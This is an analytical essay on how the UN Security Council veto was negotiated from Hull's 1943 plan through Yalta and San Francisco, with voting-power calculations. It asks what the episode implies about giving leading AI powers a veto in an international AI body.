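# The Yalta voting formula and the San Francisco bargain as a precedent for winning great-power consent to an AI body

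## How the Security Council veto works and what is argued from it about AI

The Yalta voting formula is the United Nations Security Council's rule for making decisions. Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin agreed on it at Yalta, in Crimea, in February 1945. Fifty states then accepted it at the San Francisco Conference, where they signed the UN Charter on 26 June. Any one of the Council's five permanent members can block most decisions, even when every other member supports them. The permanent members are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, China and France. Their power is usually called the veto, though the Charter does not use that word.

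Some writers on AI governance look to this episode for guidance. An international body to control the most advanced AI, or a joint project to build it, would probably fail without the leading AI powers, above all the United States and China. The United Nations also needed the great powers, and it secured their participation with a veto. One example of this work is *Research note on the UN Charter*, which van der Merwe and Hadshar wrote for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They caution that the note rests on about twenty hours of work and that no expert in the field has reviewed it.

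### What the Council can do and who can stop it

The Security Council's decisions bind every member of the United Nations, while resolutions of the General Assembly, where all members sit, carry only symbolic weight. Under Chapter VI of the Charter, the Council can investigate a dispute and recommend ways to settle it peacefully. Under Chapter VII, once it finds a threat to peace or an act of aggression, it can order economic sanctions and, if those are too weak, military force. Van der Merwe and Hadshar point out that the founders imagined a serious UN force under a Military Staff Committee, a body that the Cold War had made useless by 1948. The governments that argued over the voting rule therefore thought they were deciding who could send an army into action.

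Stalin, Roosevelt and Churchill (1945), in *The Yalta Conference*, put the rule in three clauses, which passed almost unchanged into Article 27 of the Charter:

1. Each member of the Council has one vote.
2. Decisions on procedural matters need the votes of any seven members.
3. Decisions on all other matters need seven votes that include those of all the permanent members. A party to a dispute must abstain, however, when the Council is dealing with its peaceful settlement.

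The duty of a party to a dispute to abstain does not apply to votes on enforcement. A permanent member in conflict with a neighbour cannot vote on a recommendation that the two negotiate, but it can veto sanctions against itself.

The reach of the veto depends on which decisions count as procedural. In June 1945 the four governments sponsoring the San Francisco conference (the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and China) set out their view in a joint statement, which is annexed to *Article 27*, the United Nations' own study of how the Council votes. They counted as procedural the Council's rules, its choice of president, its meetings, the creation of subsidiary bodies and invitations to other states to take part. They also accepted that no single member could prevent the Council from discussing a dispute. But they thought an investigation could begin a "chain of events"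 leading to recommendations and then enforcement, with no point at which the Council could safely withdraw, so they applied the veto from the decision to investigate onward. They added that if members disagreed over whether an important question was procedural, the veto would apply to settling that disagreement too.

Still, the limit was real. In July 1946 the Council voted nine to one, with one abstention, to let Canada join its discussion of the first report of the Atomic Energy Commission. The Soviet delegate cast the only vote against and claimed that the matter was not procedural, but the president seated the Canadian anyway.

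### The arithmetic of the formula

The Security Council of 1945 had eleven members, five permanent and six non-permanent, and needed seven votes to make a decision. An amendment that the United Nations adopted in 1963 raised the membership to fifteen and the required votes to nine, with effect from 31 August 1965. Some accounts mix up the two rules.

Under the original rule, any non-procedural decision needed the votes of all five permanent members and at least two of the six other members. Any five of those six could therefore also block a decision, because the permanent members and the one remaining state had only six of the seven votes required. The sponsoring governments pointed this out and called it a "veto" too. It is much weaker than a permanent member's veto because five governments have to agree to use it, whereas a permanent member can block a decision alone.

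A non-permanent member of the original eleven-member Council had much less power to block a decision than a permanent member. A decision needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. Fifty-seven combinations of members met that rule, each made up of the five permanent members and two to six of the other six (15 + 20 + 15 + 6 + 1). Each permanent member was indispensable in all 57. Each non-permanent member was indispensable in only 5, where it and exactly one other non-permanent member voted in favour. Without the veto, 562 combinations would have reached seven votes, while a unanimity rule would have allowed only one.

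| | 1945 to 1965 | Since 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent and non-permanent members | 5 and 6 | 5 and 10 |
| Votes needed | 7 of 11 | 9 of 15 |
| Non-permanent votes needed besides the permanent five | 2 | 4 |
| Non-permanent members who can block together | 5 | 7 |
| Winning combinations | 57 | 848 |
| Those in which a given permanent member is indispensable | 57 | 848 |
| Those in which a given non-permanent member is indispensable | 5 | 84 |
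| Equivalent weighted votes, permanent and non-permanent | 5 and 1 | 7 and 1 |
| Weighted votes needed | 27 of 31 | 39 of 45 |

The figures for the present Council come from *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (Rushdi and Rushdi, 2023). They use the Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power that counts the combinations of votes in which a member is indispensable. The index treats every combination of yes and no as equally likely, which is a poor description of the Cold War, so it measures the power members get from the voting rule, not the effect of politics. On this measure, the enlargement of 1965 raised the combined power of the non-permanent members relative to that of one permanent member. The six non-permanent members of the old Council had a combined score of 30, against 57 for one permanent member. The ten of today have 840, against 848.

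The last two rows of the table show that vote weights alone can create a veto. If each permanent member had 7 votes, each other member had 1, and a decision required 39, four permanent members and all ten others would have 38 votes, one too few. All five permanent members and three others would also have 38. This weighted rule passes and rejects exactly what the veto rule does. In general, a member can block alone whenever all the others together fall short of the required total. This test can be used to compare the Council with bodies that have no formal veto, including proposed ones. For example, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and major decisions would need two thirds, so it could block any of them.

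The equivalence holds only when every member votes yes or no. In practice, the Council has treated a permanent member's abstention as compatible with the "concurring votes" that Article 27 requires, as when it recommended Israel for membership in March 1949 although a permanent member abstained. Today a resolution passes if four permanent members and five other members support it and the fifth permanent member abstains, but those nine supporters would have only 33 of the 39 weighted votes needed. A permanent member can therefore let a decision through without supporting it, which a state with a blocking share of weighted votes usually cannot do.

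### The League of Nations: a veto that did not bring the United States in

The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had many more vetoes. Article 5 of its Covenant required every member present to agree on nearly everything except procedure, in both the Council and the Assembly. James (2023), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, counts up to 15 vetoes in the Council and 58 in the Assembly. In 1945 the sponsoring governments argued that their formula gave the great powers no new right, since the permanent members of the League Council had always had a veto. That was correct, but only the smaller states lost the veto they had held in the League.

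The United States never joined the League of Nations, although it would have had a veto there. Van der Merwe and Hadshar write that Congress rejected the League because the United States would not have had a veto. James instead attributes the decision to Article 10 of the Covenant, under which members undertook to preserve one another's territory and independence against external aggression. If the first account is right, 1919 and 1945 offer a clean comparison, since the United States stayed out of the League without a veto and joined the United Nations with one.

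The documents of 1919 support James. *Treaty of Peace with Germany* (Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, 1919) records what President Woodrow Wilson told senators on 19 August. He said that the League Council could only advise on how to carry out Article 10, and that its advice had to be unanimous, so the American vote was necessary unless the United States was a party to the quarrel. Senators therefore knew about their veto three months before they voted. Lodge nevertheless attached fourteen reservations to the treaty, and he did not ask for a right to block in any of them (*The Senate and the League of Nations*, 1919). In the second, he refused any obligation under Article 10 unless Congress accepted it in the particular case. The fourteenth does concern voting, but there he objected to the extra votes of countries with self-governing dominions, such as Britain.

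In the same debate, Senator William Borah, who opposed a League on any terms, said of the veto, "However you view the question of unanimous consent, it does not protect us." He argued that once an American delegate had voted for action, Congress would be morally unable to refuse the troops. He also argued that a country could secure unanimous consent through threats. Japan had obtained the Chinese territory of Shantung at the peace conference by threatening not to sign, and Borah expected League members to get their way by threatening to leave.

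The treaty failed on 19 November 1919, by 39 votes to 55 with Lodge's reservations and by 38 to 53 without them, according to the U.S. Senate. The next March it won a majority of 49 to 35, seven votes short of two thirds, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles*. Article 10 was only part of the reason for the defeat. Wilson had asked his supporters to vote against the version with reservations, and many Republicans would have accepted the League on Lodge's terms. The lack of a veto played no part. Van der Merwe and Hadshar give a more accurate explanation elsewhere in their note, where they describe Republican fears for American sovereignty and for the tradition of staying out of foreign entanglements.

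A veto is not enough to secure participation, because it covers only what members put to a vote, and the duty in Article 10 of the League Covenant bound them from the day they joined. The drafters of the UN Charter avoided this problem by making a member's duty to take part in enforcement depend on a Council decision, so a permanent member that can block the decision can also block the duty. An AI treaty could easily repeat the League's problem. If members had to give up certain training runs from the first day, as they would under Forethought's plan, a veto over later decisions would not satisfy a government that objected to giving them up.

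A veto may still have been necessary in 1945, but comparing the League of Nations with the United Nations cannot show this, because the United States was offered a veto in both. Other things had also changed by 1945. Van der Merwe and Hadshar themselves mention the attack on Pearl Harbor and the care that Roosevelt and Truman took to include leading Republicans in the negotiations.

### The buy-in argument

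The reasoning that leads from 1945 to a veto for the leading AI powers has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The body will fail in its purpose unless certain powers belong to it.
2. Each of those powers can afford to stay out.
3. Each will join only if it can block decisions against its vital interests.
4. The body must therefore let each of them block such decisions.

Van der Merwe and Hadshar supply much of the history for this argument, though they do not recommend a veto for an AI body. Forethought's own plan partly supports the argument, since it gives the United States a majority of the votes for feasibility. But it also lists the risk of stalemate in the Security Council as a reason against a UN-led project.

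The argument depends mostly on the third premise. For 1945, many authors treat it as beyond dispute; James quotes the judge Richard Goldstone, who has "no question" that China, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States would have stayed out without permanent seats and the veto. The sponsoring governments made a similar claim at the time, declaring that the permanent members could not be expected to take on an obligation to act "in consequence of a decision in which they had not concurred". Their declaration is some evidence, but a government that wants a veto has every reason to say that it will not join without one, so records of what each government was privately ready to give up are better evidence.

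The great powers' reason is also narrower than the veto they defended with it. It concerns the obligation to send forces or impose sanctions, but the veto also covers investigations, recommendations to the parties and the admission of new members, none of which obliges a great power to fight. Even if all three premises are granted, they justify a veto only over vital interests.

For this reason it helps to divide what the other states conceded in 1945 into four parts: that a veto existed, what it covered, who held it and how permanent it was. Van der Merwe and Hadshar think the existence of a veto was close to inevitable. James calls the vetoes "evitable" in his title, but he sets out to show that their number, holders and scope could have been different, so the two accounts are closer than they look.

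Van der Merwe and Hadshar are unsure whether the scope of the veto could have turned out differently. They note that within a couple of years the Soviet Union was using it on matters other than war and peace. (They say the same of the United States, but it cast its first veto only in 1970.) They suspect that the Cold War made this wider use very likely. They have no such doubts that the set of veto holders could have been different. France owed its seat largely to Churchill, who apparently wanted a second European power to balance American influence, and the French had to be persuaded to accept it.

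The buy-in argument gives least support to making the veto permanent, since a power may need a veto to join without needing it forever. The Charter names the five states, and any amendment requires the consent of all five, so each can block the removal of its own veto. Two of the seats have changed hands without an amendment. The People's Republic of China took over the Chinese seat in 1971, and Russia took over the Soviet seat when the Soviet Union collapsed. At least one AI proposal, Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, recommends fixed voting power for the countries in a joint project, but under an explicitly interim agreement that leaves the definitive arrangements to a later date.

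## What the great powers demanded at Dumbarton Oaks and Yalta

The United States planned for a great-power veto eight months before it began negotiating one with the Soviet Union. On 29 December 1943 Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, sent Roosevelt a draft constitution for a world organisation, reproduced in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Roosevelt* (1943). The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China would sit on an Executive Council with "indeterminate tenure", alongside elected members. All four would have to agree before the Council could impose the terms of a settlement, enforce its decisions, find that a threat or an act of aggression existed, or suppress one. Roosevelt gave the draft his general approval in February 1944.

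The veto Hull proposed was narrower than the one in the Charter. The Council could have investigated a dispute or recommended a solution by a two-thirds vote, without the agreement of all four powers. The votes of parties to a dispute would not have counted in any decision about it, even one on enforcement, so a great power could not have vetoed action against itself.

Hull's staff had not settled on unanimity either. The same draft included an alternative under which the agreement of three of the four powers would be enough. The staff considered several rules for the power that disagreed, including requiring it to carry out the decision anyway or excusing it from taking part as long as it did not obstruct the others. If excused, the United States could have stayed out of a war it opposed, but it could not have stopped the other powers from fighting it. So American planners had at least considered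 protecting their country's freedom of action by some means other than a veto.

### The deadlock at Dumbarton Oaks

American, British and Soviet delegations met at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, on 21 August 1944. The Soviet Union was neutral in the war against Japan and would not meet the Chinese, so a Chinese delegation joined a separate round after the Soviet one. On 2 October the Americans and the British briefed the Chinese on the earlier talks. The Office of the Historian's *Informal Minutes of Meeting No. 2 of the Joint Steering Committee* records that Leo Pasvolsky, the State Department's chief planner for the new organisation, said the delegations had disagreed about great-power unanimity only where a permanent member was itself in a dispute, and that Gladwyn Jebb of the British group agreed. The delegations also disagreed about whether the Council should decide by a simple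 majority or by two thirds, but the Americans were willing to give way on that.

The Americans and the British wanted the abstention rule, which would bar a state from voting on a dispute it was involved in. The Soviet delegation wanted permanent members to vote on everything, including whether the Council could take up a complaint against them. Edward Stettinius, the under secretary of state who led the American side, wrote in his *Progress Report on Dumbarton Oaks Conversations* that he had warned the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, that failure to agree on this point might endanger the whole project. Gromyko agreed that it was important and repeated his only proposal, that the powers should work out a special procedure for such cases.

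That proposal came originally from the United States, which had asked for a special procedure in a paper of 18 July but had not said what the procedure should be. The American delegation adopted the stricter British rule only during the talks, on instructions, as Stettinius explained in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius) to President Roosevelt* (1944). Stalin later reminded Roosevelt twice of the July paper.

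On 8 September Roosevelt received Gromyko in his bedroom at the White House and tried to persuade him, according to *Extracts From the Personal Diary of the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius)*. Roosevelt said that in America a husband and wife in trouble could always state their case but never vote on it, and he traced this idea of fair play to the country's founders. He also said the Soviet proposal would run into difficulty in the Senate. Gromyko indicated that he could yield on every open question except this one.

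Stalin's answer, *Marshal Stalin to President Roosevelt* (1944), reached Washington about a week later. He wanted the four powers to be unanimous "on all questions, including those which directly relate to one of these nations", and he said they had already agreed on this principle at Tehran in 1943. He added that the Soviet Union could not ignore "certain absurd prejudices" against it. Hull's planners had wanted to keep control over American forces, and an exemption from taking part would have met that concern. It would not have met Stalin's, because he expected hostile governments to outvote him.

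On 13 September a drafting group proposed as a compromise that parties to a dispute abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement but not from votes on enforcement. Pasvolsky explained to the Chinese that settling a dispute resembles the work of a court, where nobody judges his own case, while the use of force is a political decision. Jebb said at the time that the compromise had not found favour "in any high quarter", and Stettinius doubted that Roosevelt would remember its terms. With small changes, the compromise nevertheless became the Yalta formula.

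By 21 September Stettinius thought neither side would accept the other's position and advised adjourning. He worried that a public breakdown might harm military cooperation with the Soviet Union and that a long delay might help isolationists at home. The governments published their proposals in October without the voting rule. *‘Big Four’ nations reveal plan for League to ensure peace* (1944), an American press report, called the plan "admittedly incomplete" and expected Roosevelt, Stalin and Churchill to settle what remained.

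### From Roosevelt's December text to Yalta

State Department officials were more flexible in private than Stettinius had been with Gromyko. After the talks one of them, Alger Hiss, circulated a draft memorandum for the president, *Questions Left Unsettled At Dumbarton Oaks*. It called the split between settlement and enforcement the best rule for the United States, partly because it would give the country an express right to prevent any use of American forces without its consent. But Washington had heard that Britain now shared the Soviet view. If Britain and the Soviet Union both held out, the memorandum recommended accepting a full veto "reluctantly", on condition that it was explicitly temporary. The veto might last for a fixed number of years, be reconsidered after a fixed number of years, or last only as long as the number and distribution of permanent seats stayed the same.

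The abstention rule was therefore not an absolute American condition, despite what Stettinius had told Gromyko. American officials thought the public at home and abroad would accept the fallback of a temporary veto, but they intended to seek a time limit only if the Soviets refused the American formula. Stalin accepted the formula at Yalta, so they no longer had a reason to ask for one.

Roosevelt sent the compromise to Stalin on 5 December. His message and the reply are in the Soviet edition of the leaders' letters, Stalin's *Correspondence between the Chairman of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* (1944). Roosevelt accepted the Soviet position on enforcement and in return asked that parties to a dispute abstain when the Council was promoting a peaceful settlement. He said this would raise the great powers' moral prestige without endangering their vital interests. Stalin refused, in a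 letter dated 26 December in the Soviet edition and 27 December in American records. He argued that barring a permanent member from voting at any stage could allow some great powers to be played off against others, and he insisted on his "former stand".

Gromyko still sounded firm on 11 January, when he told Pasvolsky that Roosevelt's text offered nothing new. *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the Secretary of State (Pasvolsky)* (1945) records Pasvolsky's reply that it was a substantial concession, because the United States had never before officially accepted different rules for settlement and enforcement. Gromyko then suggested, as a personal idea, that the Council might discuss any matter freely, even one involving a great power, but decide nothing without unanimity.

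Roosevelt was also wavering. On the same day he met members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and, by Dean Acheson's account, went "further than expected" towards the Soviet view. Stettinius noted in *Extracts From the Diary of Edward R. Stettinius, Jr., Secretary of State* (1945) that the president expected to give way on voting while the Russians gave way on their demand for extra seats. Britain, by contrast, had come round to the compromise, as Michael Wright of the British embassy confirmed in *The Acting Counsellor of the British Embassy (Wright) to the Special Assistant* (1945).

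Stettinius presented the American formula at Yalta on 6 February, according to the minutes by the American diplomat Charles Bohlen in *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)* (Bohlen, 1945). Churchill said that the proposal had removed his earlier anxieties, and he gave Hong Kong as an example. If China demanded the colony back, Britain could not vote on how to settle the dispute, but it could veto any action to make it leave. Stalin replied that China would want a decision, not just a chance to express its opinion, and so would Egypt if it asked for the Suez Canal. He also recalled December 1939, when the League expelled the Soviet Union during its war with Finland. Churchill pointed out that the new rules made expulsion impossible without Soviet consent. Stalin answered that he was thinking of the mobilisation of opinion against one country, which no voting rule could prevent.

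The next day Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, called the proposals "entirely acceptable", according to *Bohlen Minutes* (1945). Churchill later told junior ministers that his Hong Kong example had persuaded Stalin, as one of them recorded in *Hugh Dalton Diary Entry Concerning Meeting of Churchill with Junior Ministers* (Dalton, 1945). He may have exaggerated, since Molotov credited Stettinius's explanation as well as Churchill's remarks, and Stalin had first responded to the example with an objection.

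The text accepted at Yalta differed slightly from that of 5 December in how it applied the abstention rule to a paragraph on regional organisations. The paragraph's first sentence allowed such bodies if they were consistent with the purposes of the United Nations. Under the second, the Council was to encourage them to settle local disputes. In December Roosevelt had applied the rule to the whole paragraph, but at Yalta Stettinius applied it only to the second sentence. A great power could therefore veto a finding that its own regional alliance was inconsistent with the Charter.

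The participants played down the change. Stettinius presented the new wording as the proposal of 5 December, and when Stalin asked what had changed, Roosevelt said nothing significant had. Stettinius then mentioned a minor drafting change. Two weeks earlier, in *Recommended Action on Points Which Must Be Decided at The Three-Power Meeting*, Pasvolsky had called it a "slight modification". It did not alter the provision Stalin had mainly objected to, abstention during peaceful settlement. He had said in December that he could not accept this provision, but in February he did.

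| Position | Could a permanent member vote on the peaceful settlement of its own dispute? | Could it vote on enforcement in its own dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| Hull's plan, December 1943 | No | No |
| United States and Britain at Dumbarton Oaks | No | No |
| Soviet Union until February 1945 | Yes | Yes |
| Compromise draft, 13 September 1944 | No | Yes |
| Roosevelt's text, 5 December 1944 | No | Yes |
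| Yalta formula, February 1945 | No | Yes |

The United States and Britain agreed not to apply the abstention rule to enforcement, and the Soviet Union agreed to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes. The Soviet Union gave up less, because a great power could still ignore a recommendation it disliked and then veto any attempt to enforce it. It could also veto recommendations in other states' disputes, for example to protect an ally.

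Molotov accepted the voting formula and asked for more seats in the Assembly in the same speech. In January Gromyko had brought up representation for all sixteen Soviet republics, most of which he considered more important than Liberia or Guatemala. Molotov now asked for seats for three of them, Ukraine, White Russia (today Belarus) and Lithuania, or at least two. Roosevelt referred the question to the foreign ministers, while Churchill, who wanted separate seats for the British dominions, was sympathetic. The Soviet Union got two extra seats, for Ukraine and White Russia. Bohlen's minutes record no explicit trade of seats for votes. If there was one, part of what the Soviet government got for its consent lay outside the voting rule, in a body where it had no veto.

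### Stalin and the Senate as sources of the veto

Hull's plan and the Dumbarton Oaks minutes contradict a common account that Stalin imposed the veto on reluctant allies. Soviet officials rejected that account too. Andrei Vyshinsky, the deputy foreign minister, later told other UN delegates that Roosevelt had devised the voting formula to break a deadlock, according to a record held by the National Library of New Zealand. Stalin's influence was on the scope of the veto. Before the deadlock, the American delegation had argued that a great power should not vote on its own dispute, even on enforcement, but it dropped that position afterwards.

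A rival account is that the US Senate would have rejected a Charter without the veto. Harry Truman, who became president in April 1945, wrote in his memoirs that no such arrangement could have passed. Arthur Vandenberg, the leading Republican senator on foreign policy, had noted with approval in 1944 that under Hull's plan nobody could order the United States into war without its consent. The Senate approved the Charter on 28 July 1945 by 89 votes to 2.

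Truman and Vandenberg provide good evidence that senators wanted a veto over the use of American forces. The Senate's vote for the Charter is weaker evidence. The Charter would still have had a two-thirds majority if 28 of its 89 supporters had voted against it, but nobody knows how many would have opposed a treaty without a veto, because the Senate never voted on one.

Senators' views also cannot explain how wide the veto became. Roosevelt argued for a narrower veto by telling Gromyko that senators would object to a great power voting in its own dispute. American officials made a similar case in a paper for Yalta, the Office of the Historian's *United States Delegation Memorandum* (1945), warning that the American public, the Latin American states and probably the British dominions might reject an organisation that denied them a fair position. The argument that a body must satisfy those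 whose support it needs was therefore used against the great powers' privileges as well as in favour of them.

Senate objections could also be weaker than they sounded. When Roosevelt told members of Congress about the extra Soviet seats, Vandenberg said he "deeply" disagreed, according to TIME's *The Tangled Web*, but he still voted for the Charter.

### Whose consent the organisation needed

The five states that received the same veto had made different demands. China owed its place to the United States. Lord Cranborne, a British minister, reported to the Australian prime minister in *Cranborne to Curtin* that Roosevelt was already proposing in 1943 that four powers, including China, should guarantee the peace by force. China supported the American scheme but had little part in shaping the voting rule. Its chief delegate at Dumbarton Oaks, Wellington Koo, considered voting the root of the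 whole question, but could only ask what the others had discussed. TIME reported in *The Rights of Big Nations* that China wanted every party to a dispute barred from voting on it. China thus received a wider veto than it had favoured.

France was not at Dumbarton Oaks or Yalta. The October proposals promised it a permanent seat "in due course", which Stettinius took to mean once the French could elect their own government. According to Dalton's diary, Churchill described Britain as the most favourable to France of the three allies. Churchill said that Stalin measured states by the troops, ships and aircraft they put in the field, and that the Americans took the same line. At Yalta, Britain secured an invitation for France to help sponsor the San Francisco Conference. France declined, and the conference went ahead with four sponsors.

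Roosevelt also suggested a permanent seat for Brazil in 1944, but dropped the idea after Britain and the Soviet Union opposed it and his own advisers were doubtful. Brazil joined the United Nations anyway, which shows that a state considered for a veto did not necessarily need one to join, though a stronger power might have refused.

Britain was indispensable, unlike China, France and Brazil, but its demands changed considerably. In September it opposed letting parties to a dispute vote on it, by the autumn it had reportedly adopted the Soviet view, and in January it accepted the compromise. The evidence that a power would join only with a veto is strongest for the United States and the Soviet Union, and even for them it mainly concerns decisions on the use of force.

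Diplomatic records cannot settle whether either government would really have stayed out. Stettinius said that the project might fail without the abstention rule while his department was preparing to do without it, and Stalin abandoned his "former stand" within six weeks. The American papers include private fallback positions, but the Soviet evidence is mostly letters and conversations meant to persuade the Americans, which are a poor guide to the least that Stalin would have accepted. The negotiations did not test that minimum either, because all the delegations at Dumbarton Oaks started from the premise that the use of force would require great-power unanimity.

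## What the smaller states opposed at San Francisco and what they obtained

The sponsoring governments brought the Yalta formula to San Francisco in April 1945 as a finished agreement. Dee's *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter* reports that about twenty delegations tried to narrow it.

The smaller states objected partly on grounds of status. In 1943 the great powers had promised an organisation based on the "sovereign equality" of its members, which was hard to reconcile with a privilege for five of them. Some delegations also thought it unwise to fix the permanent members in the Charter, because the organisation might then fail to adapt as power shifted. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) notes that reformers still make this complaint.

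The smaller states also objected that a permanent member that attacked a neighbour could veto sanctions against itself. A single permanent member could also block Council action on a dispute in which it had no part.

### Evatt's distinction between force and talk

Herbert Vere Evatt, Australia's minister for external affairs and a former High Court judge, became the best-known critic of the veto. He accepted that the great powers could not be made to fight against their will, and he was willing to leave them a veto over economic and military sanctions. He told reporters that they could have a veto over the shooting because they would have to do it, but "what we object to is a veto on a talking match".

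The main Australian amendment removed the veto from every step towards the peaceful settlement of a dispute and kept it for enforcement. According to James, Evatt also floated more radical ideas, under which three permanent members would have to vote no to defeat a motion, or a vetoed matter would pass to a regional organisation.

Evatt saw great-power leadership as transitional and, in a separate proposal, sought a Charter that other states could revise. An amendment would have passed if two successive Assemblies approved it by a two-thirds majority and three of the five permanent members agreed, so two permanent members could have lost their veto against their will.

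Evatt thus conceded everything that the great powers' best argument, about the obligation to act, could justify.

### The questionnaire

The committee responsible for the Council's voting rule began its debate on 17 May. Forde and Evatt reported to Australia's acting prime minister that New Zealand had asked the sponsors exactly which decisions the veto covered (*Forde and Evatt to Chifley*, 1945). Only Britain replied, through Sir Alexander Cadogan, who gave his personal opinion that a permanent member could block a recommendation but not an investigation. Evatt, who disliked the veto far more than Cadogan did, thought the text allowed a permanent member to block both.

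Fourteen delegations strongly supported Australia in that debate, including Canada, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and Egypt. The four sponsors opposed Australia, with support from Ukraine, White Russia, Czechoslovakia, Norway and Yugoslavia. South Africa said it would vote for the formula only to keep the great powers together. France took the same position, although its amendments would have freed recommendations from the veto.

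The Soviet representative then suggested a questionnaire, which a subcommittee drew up. The Australians wrote fifteen questions as a basis, and the sponsors received the full list on 22 May. The list is usually called the 23 questions, though Forde and Evatt counted 22. Question 19 asked whether the veto would apply when members disagreed over whether a matter was procedural.

The sponsors had trouble agreeing on a reply, and the Americans disagreed among themselves. On 26 May, according to the minutes of the United States Delegation (1945), Senator Vandenberg asked why the veto should cover investigations at all. Pasvolsky answered that the other three sponsors and France had settled that point. Vandenberg said he accepted the Yalta formula only because he had to. Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, was willing to agree to something he did not believe in but would not say he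 believed in it. Nelson Rockefeller, who handled relations with Latin America, thought it impossible to justify a veto over peaceful settlement.

Even Vandenberg would have preferred a narrower veto. He defended the formula because Roosevelt had agreed to it and because the four great powers, having settled it among themselves before the conference, could change it only unanimously.

### The Soviet claim that even discussion could be vetoed

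The questionnaire exposed a disagreement that the Yalta wording had hidden. On 1 June the Soviet government replied that the Council could not even discuss a dispute unless the permanent members were unanimous. The other four powers rejected this.

Stettinius, now secretary of state, argued with Gromyko on 4 June over whether a permanent member could block discussion of a dispute. *Memorandum by Mr. Robert W. Hartley of the United States Delegation* (Hartley, 1945) records the conversation. Gromyko held that a discussion could be the most important link in a chain of events ending in war, and that a permanent member would block one only in rare cases. Pasvolsky asked how a member could refuse to discuss a situation before hearing what it was. Stettinius read out the explanation he had given at Yalta, but Gromyko called it only an interpretation of the agreement. When Stettinius said that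 so little divided them, Gromyko asked why the Americans did not accept the Soviet view.

The Soviet side also found a weakness in the American position. Pasvolsky said that no vote was needed to begin a discussion, but that the veto would apply to a motion to end one. The adviser Sergei Golunsky pointed out that a single permanent member could then keep a discussion going but could not prevent it from starting.

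Harry Hopkins, once Roosevelt's closest adviser, was already in Moscow to negotiate over Poland. Stettinius had reminded him and Ambassador Averell Harriman, in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union*, that the Yalta minutes supported free discussion. Hopkins raised the matter with Stalin on 6 June. According to James, Stalin asked Molotov in Russian what the dispute was about, as if he had never heard of it, then called it "an insignificant matter" and accepted the American position. Gromyko announced the change in San Francisco the next afternoon.

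Stettinius later wrote that there would have been no United Nations if Stalin had backed his negotiators. James suggests that Stalin could be generous because he had largely got his way over Poland. But the concession had some substance, because free discussion allows states to mobilise opinion against one country, which Stalin had worried about at Yalta. In one conversation, he gave up a demand that Gromyko had presented two days earlier as a serious danger to the conference, so the great powers' stated conditions were not always their real ones.

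### The sponsors' statement and the double veto

The sponsoring governments issued their joint reply on 7 June, and newspapers carried it in Official News Service's *Voting Procedure*. The reply confirmed the free discussion that Stalin had conceded but kept the veto over the steps that followed, even a recommendation that every party had requested.

The governments gave a specific answer only to Question 19 and said that their general statement made the other answers clear. They expected few disputes over which matters were procedural, since the Charter indicated how to vote on most of them, but said the veto would apply to any dispute that arose.

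A permanent member can therefore block a proposal by voting no twice, which is called the "double veto". Suppose nine of the original eleven Council members consider a proposal procedural and one permanent member does not. That member can vote no on the preliminary question of whether the proposal is procedural, which makes it a matter of substance, and then defeat it with a second no vote. James remarks that he might have advised the smaller states not to ask a question unless they knew the answer. In practice the double veto has mattered little, and the Council has not voted on such a preliminary question since 1959.

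The statement's main defence was its comparison with the League of Nations. At the Chinese delegation's request, it included a sentence denying that the permanent members were gaining a new right. According to the statement, a state could stop an investigation into its own conduct in most League disputes because even the parties' votes counted towards the required unanimity, and the new Council, with fewer vetoes, would be harder to obstruct.

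That is a fair argument against restoring the League's rule, but Evatt's amendment would have made obstruction even rarer. The sponsors replied with their "chain of events" argument, that an investigation might lead to enforcement. But a permanent member could have waited and vetoed the enforcement itself. Under Evatt's amendment, it would have risked embarrassment if the Council recommended something it disliked, but not a war it had refused to join.

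### Connally's threat and the votes

Senator Tom Connally, a Texas Democrat on the American delegation, put the sponsors' position more bluntly. He told the delegates they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but that they could also say, "We tore up the Charter!" He ripped up his copy of the draft and threw the pieces on the table.

The Australian amendment failed by 10 votes to 20, with 15 abstentions and 5 delegations absent. Evatt (1945) reported the result in *Evatt to Chifley* at 1.15 a.m. on 13 June, a few minutes after the vote. New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba voted with Australia. Belgium, Canada and India abstained, though they had declared support for Australia's general position. Australia's side had numbered fifteen delegations in May, including its own, and at least six of them did not vote for the amendment.

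The committee then approved the Yalta formula by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions. Colombia and Cuba voted against. The vote probably took place on about 13 June. James dates it to 20 June, but he cites document 956, and in the official index to the conference papers (United Nations 1955), documents 944 and 945 are dated 13 June and document 995 is dated 15 June. The committee's parent body, Commission III, met on 20 June, which may explain James's date.

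Although the vote for the formula was lopsided, the fifteen delegations that abstained could have defeated it. Committees adopted each part of the Charter by two thirds of the votes cast, so if all fifteen had voted no, the formula would have had 30 votes out of 47, two short of what it needed. The smaller states still could not have passed their own rule. Even with the votes of every abstaining and absent delegation, the Australian amendment would have had 30 votes out of 50, when it needed 34.

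### Who could walk away

The abstainers' choice was between the Yalta formula and deadlock. Whether deadlock would have ended the project depended on who could afford to leave.

James thinks the United Nations could not have existed without vetoes for at least the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Connally said that the United States could make an alliance with Britain and Russia "and be done with it". France and China had no comparable alternative. Even so, any of the five could keep the Charter from taking effect, because it had to be ratified by all of them and by a majority of the other signatories. A smaller state that stayed out would have given up its own membership without blocking the Charter, unless many others stayed out too.

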